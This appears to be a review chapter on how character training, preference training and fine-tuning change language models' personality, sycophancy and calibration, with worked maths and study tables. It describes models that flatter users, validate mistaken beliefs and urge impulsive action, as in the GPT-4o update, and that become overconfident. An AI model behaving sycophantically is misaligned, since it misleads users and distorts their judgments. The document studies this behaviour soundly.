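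Anthropic bases its character training on Constitutional AI and aims for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, according to Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*. Neither company has published the full procedure. Maiya and colleagues therefore built an open version and used it to give 11 characters, including humorous, sarcastic, loving and deliberately harmful ones, to each of three small chat models. It has three steps:

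1. A person writes about ten statements in the first person. One for the humorous character is about finding thoughtful ways to bring levity to serious subjects.
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the statements and answers a set of prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts without them. DPO then treats the larger model's answers as preferred and the small model's as rejected.
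3. The resulting model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and SFT trains it on these texts.

The second step labels each answer by which model wrote it, without any human or model comparing the answers, so training may also pass on habits of GLM 4.5 Air that are unrelated to the character. The published examples show a change more in manner than in substance. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama 3.1 8B refuses in one short sentence. The caring version gently suggests healthier approaches, the sarcastic one jokes about Arnold Schwarzenegger, and neither tells the user where to buy steroids.

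The researchers tested whether a model's character persists under slight pressure. They added instructions to 500 prompts telling the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self, then used a classifier to predict from each answer which of the 11 characters the model had been given. Models that got their character from a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The trained models kept theirs more often on average. In a second test, the original model wrote the first answer, and the trained model had to respond to "Tell me more". Models trained with only the DPO step sometimes slipped into the style of the preceding text. The third training step helped, raising the classifier's F1 score from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

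Maiya and colleagues also tested for changes they had not written down. They gave the model two traits in the system prompt, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without naming it. A judge model, GLM 4.5 Air, then guessed the choice from the answer. Over 25,000 answers, these guesses gave each of about 150 traits an Elo score. The three models' rankings of the traits correlated at 0.44 on average before training and at 0.87 after training on the loving character, so training gave quite different models similar personalities. GLM 4.5 Air had also written the preferred answers, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that such model-based measures may be circular. They did not test whether a user who dislikes the character can easily get a different tone.

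Changing the character evidently affected more than the models' manner, though not in a consistent direction. The paper says that only the harmful character noticeably reduced scores on standard tests, but in its own results Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.4 with the loving character and to 47.9 with one devoted to human flourishing. These drops are several times the standard error. Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, rose by more than 10 points, and Gemma 3 4B's TruthfulQA score rose slightly.

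### When people reward agreement

People like to be agreed with, and preference data reflects this. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat. It also found that in human comparisons of the kind used in RLHF, an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. As with lists and bold text, reinforcement learning can turn a mild tendency in the labels into a strong one in the model. These findings don't show that RLHF is the only source of sycophancy, since people also flatter each other in the text used for pretraining and SFT.

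The best-documented failure of this kind is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. It was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive, but the model flattered users. OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are human feedback, but training on them isn't RLHF in the strict sense if the reward comes from ratings of single answers rather than comparisons. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and added fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

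The weakening can happen without any change to the main signal. In the made-up example below, a frank answer and a flattering one each get two scores, which training adds together with different weights.

| Answer | Main reward | User approval | Total at 80% and 20% | Total at 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The main reward still scores the frank answer higher by the same margin, but with the second set of weights the flattering answer gets a higher total reward. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because the company has not published its actual weights or any results from training with one change removed at a time. The earlier post attributed the problem more simply to too much focus on short-term feedback.

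Several kinds of test failed to stop the release. Scores on OpenAI's evaluation datasets looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but this was weak reassurance because the trial and the new reward both relied on much the same thing, user approval. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it because the users' reactions were positive.

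By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to offer several default personalities, arguing that one default cannot suit 500 million weekly users.

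Users' approval is a poor guide to whether agreement helps them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* summarizes 2026 experiments in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, in which people preferred validating answers from a model, but the validation changed their judgments of responsibility and their intentions to repair a relationship. The review also cites a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues in which users pushed back increasingly hard against medical answers from ten models. How well the models resisted depended on the clinical task and on how they responded to the pressure, so a single sycophancy score can hide this variation.

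Shi and colleagues used such a score, from a test in which the model must choose between options, one of which matches the user's view. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct chose the sycophantic option 96.3% of the time and Qwen3 8B 93.6%. Even with the best of their eight prompts, Llama still chose it 77.2% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 89.0%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary conversation, because the models are small or older and a forced choice rules out answers such as "it depends".

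### Warmth as a training target

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a model trained only to sound kinder stays as accurate. Their study, published in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used five chat models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers more warmly without changing their meaning or accuracy. Then they fine-tuned each model on the rewritten answers.

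The training was SFT, with no reward model and no comparisons. The result is therefore evidence about training for warmth by any method, not about RLHF specifically. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters who favour warmth over correctness could cause the same trade-off through RLHF, but did not test this.

Before the training, the models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the model and the test. Afterwards, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The researchers also added a sentence or two to the questions, in which the user, for example, mentioned a feeling or gave a wrong answer as their own belief. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

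| What the user's message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| A relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| An incorrect belief | 11.0 |
| An incorrect belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives error rates 10 to 30 points higher, which must refer to the worse combinations of model and message, because the average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points. The effect on sycophancy is also smaller than 11.0 points. Warm models already made about 7 more errors per 100 questions when the user stated no mistaken belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points come from a greater tendency to agree with the user's mistake.

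Several checks suggest that warmth was responsible. The warm models did about as well as the originals on mathematics and on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The most useful check was to repeat the training for three of the models with the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also tended to cause errors, but less consistently than fine-tuning.

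The study's definition of warmth may explain part of the result. The rewritten answers were supposed to include expressions of empathy, informal language and validation. Validating someone's feelings is different from validating their claims, but a model trained on thousands of validating answers could easily learn to do both. Warmth can also include correcting someone kindly, and Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement.

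### A challenge to the warmth result

Shi and colleagues argue that training on the conversations themselves, rather than the warmth, caused most of the damage. The cold rewriting was not a neutral control, because direct and concise answers could improve accuracy on their own. They rebuilt the experiment with 15,870 conversations and included a version that kept ChatGPT's original answers. The table gives scores before training, after training on the unchanged answers, and after training on the warm ones. MASK tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states.

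| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66 / 64 / 60 | 54 / 49 / 45 | 49 / 35 / 44 |
| TruthfulQA | 74 / 65 / 65 | 82 / 73 / 76 | 73 / 70 / 71 |
| MedQA | 59 / 57 / 56 | 66 / 63 / 62 | 68 / 58 / 59 |
| MASK | 50 / 34 / 42 | 31 / 63 / 65 | 68 / 42 / 57 |

In 8 of these 12 comparisons, the warm version did at least as well as the version trained on unchanged answers, which is strong evidence against blaming every loss after warmth training on warmth. It doesn't overturn the earlier study, though. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, which gives a model more opportunity to drift from its original abilities, whereas the cold models in the earlier study had mostly kept their accuracy. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, where tone has little chance to affect the answer. On TriviaQA, where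 the model writes its own answer, Llama and Qwen lost about 4 more points after training on warm answers than on unchanged ones, although with 500 questions a difference of that size could be noise.

The results of their second experiment conflict even more with the paper's title. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, to reduce the effect of the mismatch between training and testing. In one version, every answer was warm. In the other, the tone depended on the subject: direct for mathematics and law, professional for medicine and safety, firm where a user might be seeking agreement, and warm for emotional support. Training on the all-warm version lowered TruthfulQA scores by at most 2 points, but honesty scores on MASK dropped in all three models, from 50 to 27 for Llama, from 31 to 22 for Qwen and from 68 to 55 for DeepSeek-R1. With the varied tone, the MASK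 scores were 42 for Llama, 51 for Qwen and 62 for DeepSeek-R1.

Choosing the tone by subject therefore preserved honesty better than constant warmth, and the firm examples reduced sycophancy somewhat. Llama's rate of non-sycophantic choices rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, while constant warmth left it at 3.7%. The model still sided with the user about nine times out of ten. Its score on a coding test also fell from 43 to 32.

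## Confidence in the model's token probabilities

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each letter a probability. If it gives B 80%, its token-probability confidence in B is 80%, even if it writes only "B". By this measure, base models tend to be fairly well calibrated, while finished assistants are usually overconfident. The training objectives explain much of the difference in principle, but it is harder to establish how much each stage of training contributes.

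### Why predicting text favours calibration

Pretraining and SFT both minimize the negative log probability of the next token. Suppose a model cannot tell the questions in some group apart, and A is the right answer to 70% of them. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, and B the rest, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the first is right 70% of the time. If a model gives the first answer probability $p$, its average log loss is $-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$. This is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where it equals 0.61. Overconfidence raises the loss, to 0.76 at $p = 0.9$. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, which keeps rising until $p = 1$. Training on a reward can therefore push a model towards certainty even when the reward scores every answer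 correctly.

The loss argument applies most simply to answers of one token. For longer answers, the probability of any exact wording is a poor measure of the model's confidence, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence over meanings. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if, for example, the majority answer is right 70% of the time on questions where 70% of its answers agree.

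Pretraining doesn't directly optimize for this property, but Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why it appears. Suppose that when 70% of a model's samples agree on an answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its loss by making every wording of the majority answer slightly less probable on such questions, and a well-trained model should already include such an easy improvement. They prove that perfect calibration is equivalent to having no improvement of this kind left. The claim that training finds these improvements when they are easy to learn relies on weaker proofs and on experiments. It also requires that the model be able to predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing one.

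### What a penalized reward does to the odds

In RLHF, the KL penalty holds back the push towards certainty. For a single prompt, and without InstructGPT's extra pretraining term, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The best possible $\pi$ is the one behind RLHF's loss of diversity. To derive it, define

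$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the starting probability times the exponential of the ratio of reward to penalty weight, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

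Suppose the starting model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, the reward is 1 point higher for the first, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds go from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^{2} \approx 11.1$, which raises the first answer's probability to about 92%. The change reflects no new information about the question, so if the original 60% was well calibrated, the model will still be right 60% of the time while giving its answer a probability of 92%.

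*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor calibration to "preference collapse", in which a model favours the preferred answer more strongly than people do. A reward gap of 1 between two answers predicts that 73% of labelers would choose the higher-scoring one. If both answers start out equally probable, the formula implies that a model trained with $\beta = 1$ will write that answer 73% of the time, matching the labelers, while one trained with $\beta = 0.5$ will write it 88% of the time. DPO can go further, because its loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens.

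Xiao and colleagues argue that the collapse extends to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right. This is plausible, but their experiments mainly document the overconfidence and ways to reduce it, and do not trace it to particular preference pairs.

### When training acts like a lower temperature

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities when it generates text. At temperature $T$, a one-token answer has a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)^{1/T}$, so values below 1 favour answers that were already likely. Now suppose that the reward is proportional to the starting log probability, $r(y) = c\log\pi_0(y)$. The optimum becomes

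$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{(c/\beta)\log\pi_0(y)} = \pi_0(y)^{1 + c/\beta}$$

This is exactly what the starting model would produce at a temperature of $T = \beta/(\beta + c)$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.75$, for instance, $T$ is 0.4. An answer that started at 60% against one alternative rises to 73%, and one that started at 90% rises to 99.6%. Running the trained model at a temperature of 2.5 undoes the change completely, because $0.4 \times 2.5 = 1$. (For longer answers the match is only approximate, since sampling applies the temperature one token at a time.)

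The reward may favor an answer that started out less probable, though. Suppose two questions each have two possible answers, which the model starts at 60% and 40%, with $\beta = 0.5$ again. On the first question, the reward is 1 point higher for the likelier answer, which rises from 60% to 92%. On the second, it is 1 point higher for the less likely answer, which rises from 40% to 83%. A temperature of about 5.9 brings the first answer back to 60% but only lowers the second to 57%. No single temperature can restore the original probabilities on both questions, because changing the temperature never changes which answer is more probable.

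### Measurements at each stage

Few studies measure calibration after every stage of training. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does so for Tülu 3 8B, using 22,267 short factual questions. It counts an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 95%. The table shows the share of all questions that received confident answers. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens.

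| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Llama 3.1 8B) | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO (mostly AI preferences) | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% | 2.15 |
| Final (RLVR) | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% | 1.94 |

Confident answers became about four times as common, and the share of them that were wrong a little more than tripled. Together, these changes made confident errors almost 14 times as common, the kind of figure that Huang and colleagues emphasize. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose by about 4 percentage points with SFT, 4 with DPO and 2 with RLVR, so preference training accounts for only part of the increase.

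The 13% figure is also not as bad as it looks next to a threshold of 95%. The answers were about three tokens long, and three tokens at 95% each give the whole answer a probability of only 86%. The trend across stages is therefore more informative than the level. The preprint's numbers also need an independent check, because its tables contradict each other. In one, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy falls from 55.3% to 45.6% after tuning, while in another it rises on both sets of questions that make up the total.

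Nakkiran and colleagues used their meaning-based measure to compare three stages of another model, Mistral 7B. The base model and the SFT version were both fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained with DPO was clearly worse. This fits their theory, which covers both pretraining and SFT because they use the same loss. It is also the clearer evidence of the two studies about preference training, since calibration worsened mainly at that step. However, the DPO data came from AI judgements, so neither study isolates the effect of human preferences.

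Another way to separate the stages is to train one model on the same questions with different objectives. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) did this with Qwen3 4B Instruct on seven tasks in *Know When You're Wrong*. For tasks with fixed options, they measured confidence by the probabilities of the options. For open questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The DPO pairs contrasted right answers with wrong ones, so this experiment used no human preferences either.

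| Qwen3 4B Instruct | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but ECE fell with all three methods, and only DPO lowered AUROC. The experiment shows convincingly that SFT can correct overconfidence left by reinforcement learning, at least on tasks like those in the training data. Because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, the experiment does not show that GRPO or DPO makes a well-calibrated model worse.

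The repair made the probabilities much more useful. Xie, Liu and Yao built a system that looked up documents only when the model's confidence in its first answer was below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search from 25% to only 31%, because nearly all the confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%, so a developer could choose how cautious the system should be.

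*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast between SFT and GRPO when both start from the same base models. GRPO improved accuracy more but left the models overconfident, while SFT calibrated them much better, even on unfamiliar data. The paper's explanation is that nearly every answer sampled from the base models ended in a decision with a very high probability, so there were almost no lower-confidence answers for the reward to reinforce.

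### Comparisons of base models with finished assistants

The best-known evidence, OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), is older and less precise. It plots the model's confidence against its accuracy on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The ECE was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training. The second plot is labeled "ppo", but that model had also been through SFT, and OpenAI published no plot for the model after SFT alone. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites the report as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF both hurt calibration, but the report supports this only for the two combined.

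Prompt format can also account for some of the gap, because researchers usually give a base model a few solved examples and give an assistant its normal chat markers. Huang and colleagues tested finished assistants with both formats. The table counts confident errors.

| Model | Base, bare prompt | Assistant, bare prompt | Assistant, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
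| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts support this only for Mistral. With a bare prompt, 51% of the increase over the base model remained for Mistral, 34% for Qwen and 15% for Llama. The rest of the increase is also an effect of training, which tied the assistant's behaviour to the chat format. But a comparison that changes the prompt and the weights together overstates how much the model's probabilities have shifted in general.

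Base models, too, are well calibrated only when the prompt format is suitable. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's largest base model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration because the model chose it too rarely.

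### Repairing calibration after training

Kadavath and colleagues also tested an assistant that Anthropic had trained from these models with RLHF. Its calibration looked very poor at first, but raising the temperature of its probabilities to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests, with no further training. By the mathematics above, this would happen if RLHF had acted roughly like sampling at a temperature of 0.4. Anthropic had already noticed that its RLHF models' gender-bias scores resembled those of a base model at a lower temperature.

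This result suggests that the training exaggerated the differences in probability between the model's answers without changing their order much. A reward could do that if people tended to like the answers that were already probable, though the experiment did not measure this. Kadavath and colleagues called it a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

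Later results partly support the warning. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted a single temperature to another RLHF model, Llama 2 7B Chat, which reduced its ECE on MMLU only from 0.298 to 0.270. However, they fitted the temperature to ordinary chat answers, in which most tokens don't carry facts, so a temperature that suits those answers may not suit exam questions.

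Their alternative adds a small network that takes the model's internal state as input and sets a separate temperature for each token. They train it on the same chat answers. When the model's top choice matches the next token in the answer, the loss falls as confidence in that token rises. Otherwise, the loss falls as the probability is spread more evenly over the whole vocabulary. Because each temperature rescales all the options for a token together, the top choice never changes.

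| Llama 2 7B Chat, ECE | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.298 | 0.221 | 0.507 |
| One temperature | 0.270 | 0.187 | 0.492 |
| A temperature for each token | 0.125 | 0.069 | 0.197 |

The improvement is large, but only part of it comes from the adaptive temperatures for which the method is named. With an ordinary loss, they reduced the ECE on MMLU only to 0.226. A loss that treats wrong predictions differently reduced it to 0.125, but the single temperature was fitted without that loss.

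Xiao and colleagues fitted a temperature to multiple-choice questions instead, and it worked much better. They compared it with fine-tuning each model on the right answers to 3,000 exam questions. The table gives the ECE on held-out questions from the same sets, then on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions they had not trained on.

| Model | Before repair | One temperature | Fine-tuned on answers |
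|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO) | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B (DPO) | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B (DPO) | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

On familiar questions, scaling with a single temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error, and fine-tuning did better for every model. On new questions, fine-tuning was clearly better for Olmo and Mistral, about equal for Tülu and slightly worse for Vicuna. Fine-tuning did little harm to chat quality. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the fine-tuned models won between 46% and 62% of the time against the originals.

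This repair has a limit. When the team also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, Tülu's accuracy on familiar questions rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090, compared with 0.024 after the lighter training. The researchers take this as a sign that a model cannot be perfectly calibrated past a certain accuracy, but overfitting to exam questions seems just as likely an explanation.

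Xiao and colleagues picked the four models for their poor calibration, so they do not represent assistants in general. Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B assistant was decently calibrated in their tests. They also describe Vicuna as trained with RLHF, although its developers made it by SFT on conversations with ChatGPT. If Vicuna had no RLHF, its ECE of 0.142 shows that a model can be poorly calibrated without any preference training of its own.

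### Confidence after reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on base models and assistants from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were semantically calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many of the assistants were not calibrated this way, usually because they were overconfident.

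Asking models to reason before answering changed their calibration. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. The most common of their 50 answers was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50. Assistants that reasoned first were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder ones. Poor calibration after reasoning can therefore be underconfidence or overconfidence, and it can appear without any preference training.

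The theory explains this with its condition that a model must be able to predict its own answers in advance. To test the condition, the team trained a small add-on to each of several Qwen 2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. When the add-on predicted this well, the model was usually well calibrated. It mostly failed when the model used long reasoning, because such reasoning is meant to reach an answer that the model could not have given immediately.

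For reasoning models, the result depends on when the researcher measures confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better once it had committed to a line of reasoning. At that point, the confidence of a model trained by SFT separated them less well, perhaps because its reasoning always followed similar patterns. A single ECE for the final answer would not show this difference.

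### Matching a requested distribution

A model's probabilities can also be wrong when no answer is more correct than another. A user who asks many times for a random city should get many different cities, but assistants often repeat the same few. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested whether training could correct this. Calibration here means matching the distribution the user asked for, rather than the chance of being right.

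In one study, researchers fine-tuned 12 models, nearly all of them already trained as assistants, on requests for one random number from a named distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and spread. One version of the training gave the model the correct probability of every possible next token. The other showed it many numbers drawn from the distribution. Neither version used preference data. On 12 kinds of distribution not in the training data, both versions typically cut the error by a factor of two to four.

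Changing the temperature was not a substitute for the training. Even when the researchers chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, the original version beat both trained versions for only one of the 12 models, the smallest Qwen. A higher temperature makes unlikely numbers more common, but it also makes text that is not a number more common.

The training carried over to some requests in ordinary language. When asked 100 times for something like a random city or animal, Qwen3 14B gave different answers 11% of the time before the training and 49% of the time after the first kind of training. Three of the smaller models became more repetitive instead. Scores on school mathematics also fell substantially on average, possibly because the training used only short answers without reasoning.

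## Confidence the model states in its answers

Chatbot users don't see the model's token probabilities, and many companies withhold them even from developers. Users see the confidence the model puts into words, such as "I'm 90% sure" or "it's probably Lisbon". The model generates these words the same way it generates the rest of its text. It writes "90%" because those words are likely to come next, and the figure need not match the probability it gave to "Lisbon". A model can therefore be more overconfident in its token probabilities than in its wording, or the reverse.

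### Asking for a number or a phrase

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared several ways of asking a model for its confidence:

- **A number.** The prompt asks for the model's best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is correct.
- **A phrase.** The model picks from a list that runs from "almost certain" to "almost no chance".
- **Several guesses.** The model gives, for example, four guesses with a probability for each, and the researcher keeps the one with the highest probability.

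The request can come with the question or in a follow-up message after the model has answered.

To measure the calibration of a phrase such as "likely", a researcher must first assign it a probability. Tian and colleagues took these values from a survey that asked 123 people what such phrases meant to them. A researcher can also use the model's accuracy on the answers it marks with the phrase. Suppose a model marks 200 answers as "likely" and gets 110 of them, or 55%, right. If people take "likely" to mean 70%, the model is overconfident by 15 points. If the researcher instead sets "likely" to 55%, the calibration error on similar questions will be small. The second method is useful to a developer who has questions with known answers, but a user will still read "likely" as about 70%.

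### Two readings of the same model

Tian and colleagues tested five assistants trained with RLHF. Most didn't provide token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and instead used the share that agreed with the most common answer. The table gives the ECE on 1,000 science questions from SciQ.

| Model | Sampled answers | One guess with a number | Four guesses with numbers | Phrase, survey value | Phrase, value from model's record |
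|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 | 0.166 | 0.064 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.148 | 0.028 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 | 0.253 | 0.089 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.238 | 0.049 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.071 | 0.019 |

Stated confidence was often better calibrated than the sampled probabilities, even though no one had trained these models specifically to state it well. But on SciQ, asking GPT-3.5 for a number with one guess barely helped, and it worsened calibration for both Claude models. Most of the improvement there came from asking for four guesses. Psychologists have found that people also become less overconfident when they consider alternatives first. On TriviaQA, a single guess was enough to lower GPT-3.5's ECE from 0.140 to 0.068.

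Asking for more guesses seems to have lowered the model's stated confidence without making that confidence much more informative. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate the remaining answers would be as a system withheld more of the least confident ones. For GPT-3.5 on SciQ, this score was 0.752 with sampled answers, 0.744 with one guess and 0.763 with four. Fitting a temperature to the one-guess confidences reduced their ECE to 0.084, close to the ECE for four guesses without a fitted temperature. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the score fell from 0.865 with sampled answers to 0.793 with one stated guess, although the ECE improved.

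These ECE values may not be comparable with those in other studies, so comparisons within the table are safer. Tian and colleagues describe their measure as an average of squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, while the usual ECE averages the gaps themselves. A gap of 25 points contributes 0.25 to the usual measure but only about 0.06 when squared.

### Before and after tuning

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their finished versions on four-option questions from MMLU. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 and 30 billion, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 27 billion.

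The first comparison used token probabilities. With the same bare prompt for both versions, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points, from 0.062 to 0.193. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE, so the change in weights accounts for about 83% of the total increase in ECE. Huang and colleagues found that the chat format played a much larger role in Llama and Qwen, but they counted confident errors on short factual questions without answer options, where the format can change the form of the answer more.

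Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured stated confidence by showing the model each of the four options as the answer and asking how confident it was that the answer was correct. For confidence stated in phrases, they used seven phrases, scored at even intervals from "very low" (0) to "very high" (1). They also asked whether the answer was true and recorded the probability of the token "true", which is a token-probability measure even though the prompt asks for a judgement. The table gives the average ECE.

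| How they measured confidence | Base model | Tuned, bare prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the four options | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.549 | 0.608 |
| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

Calibration was worse on every measure after tuning. But the base models' stated percentages were already poorly calibrated, so tuning didn't take away an existing ability to state confidence accurately.

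The large errors in the last two rows are partly due to the test's design. It covers all four answer options, three of which are always wrong, and in normal use the model would never have given most of those answers. Added up over the four options, stated confidence averaged as much as 315%, or about 79% per option, although only one option can be right. A model that said 25% every time would have had an ECE of zero. The probabilities of the four option letters can't add up to more than 100%, which leaves much less room for this kind of error. The table is good evidence that tuning made each measure worse, but it can't show whether token probabilities or stated confidence is more reliable in ordinary use.

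The two studies are compatible because their main experiments made different comparisons. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities in tuned models, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared tuned models with their base models. Suppose a model's token probabilities have an ECE of 0.05 before tuning and 0.25 after it, and its stated confidence after tuning has an ECE of 0.15. The first comparison would show that stated confidence is the better guide in the tuned model, and the second would show that tuning harmed calibration.

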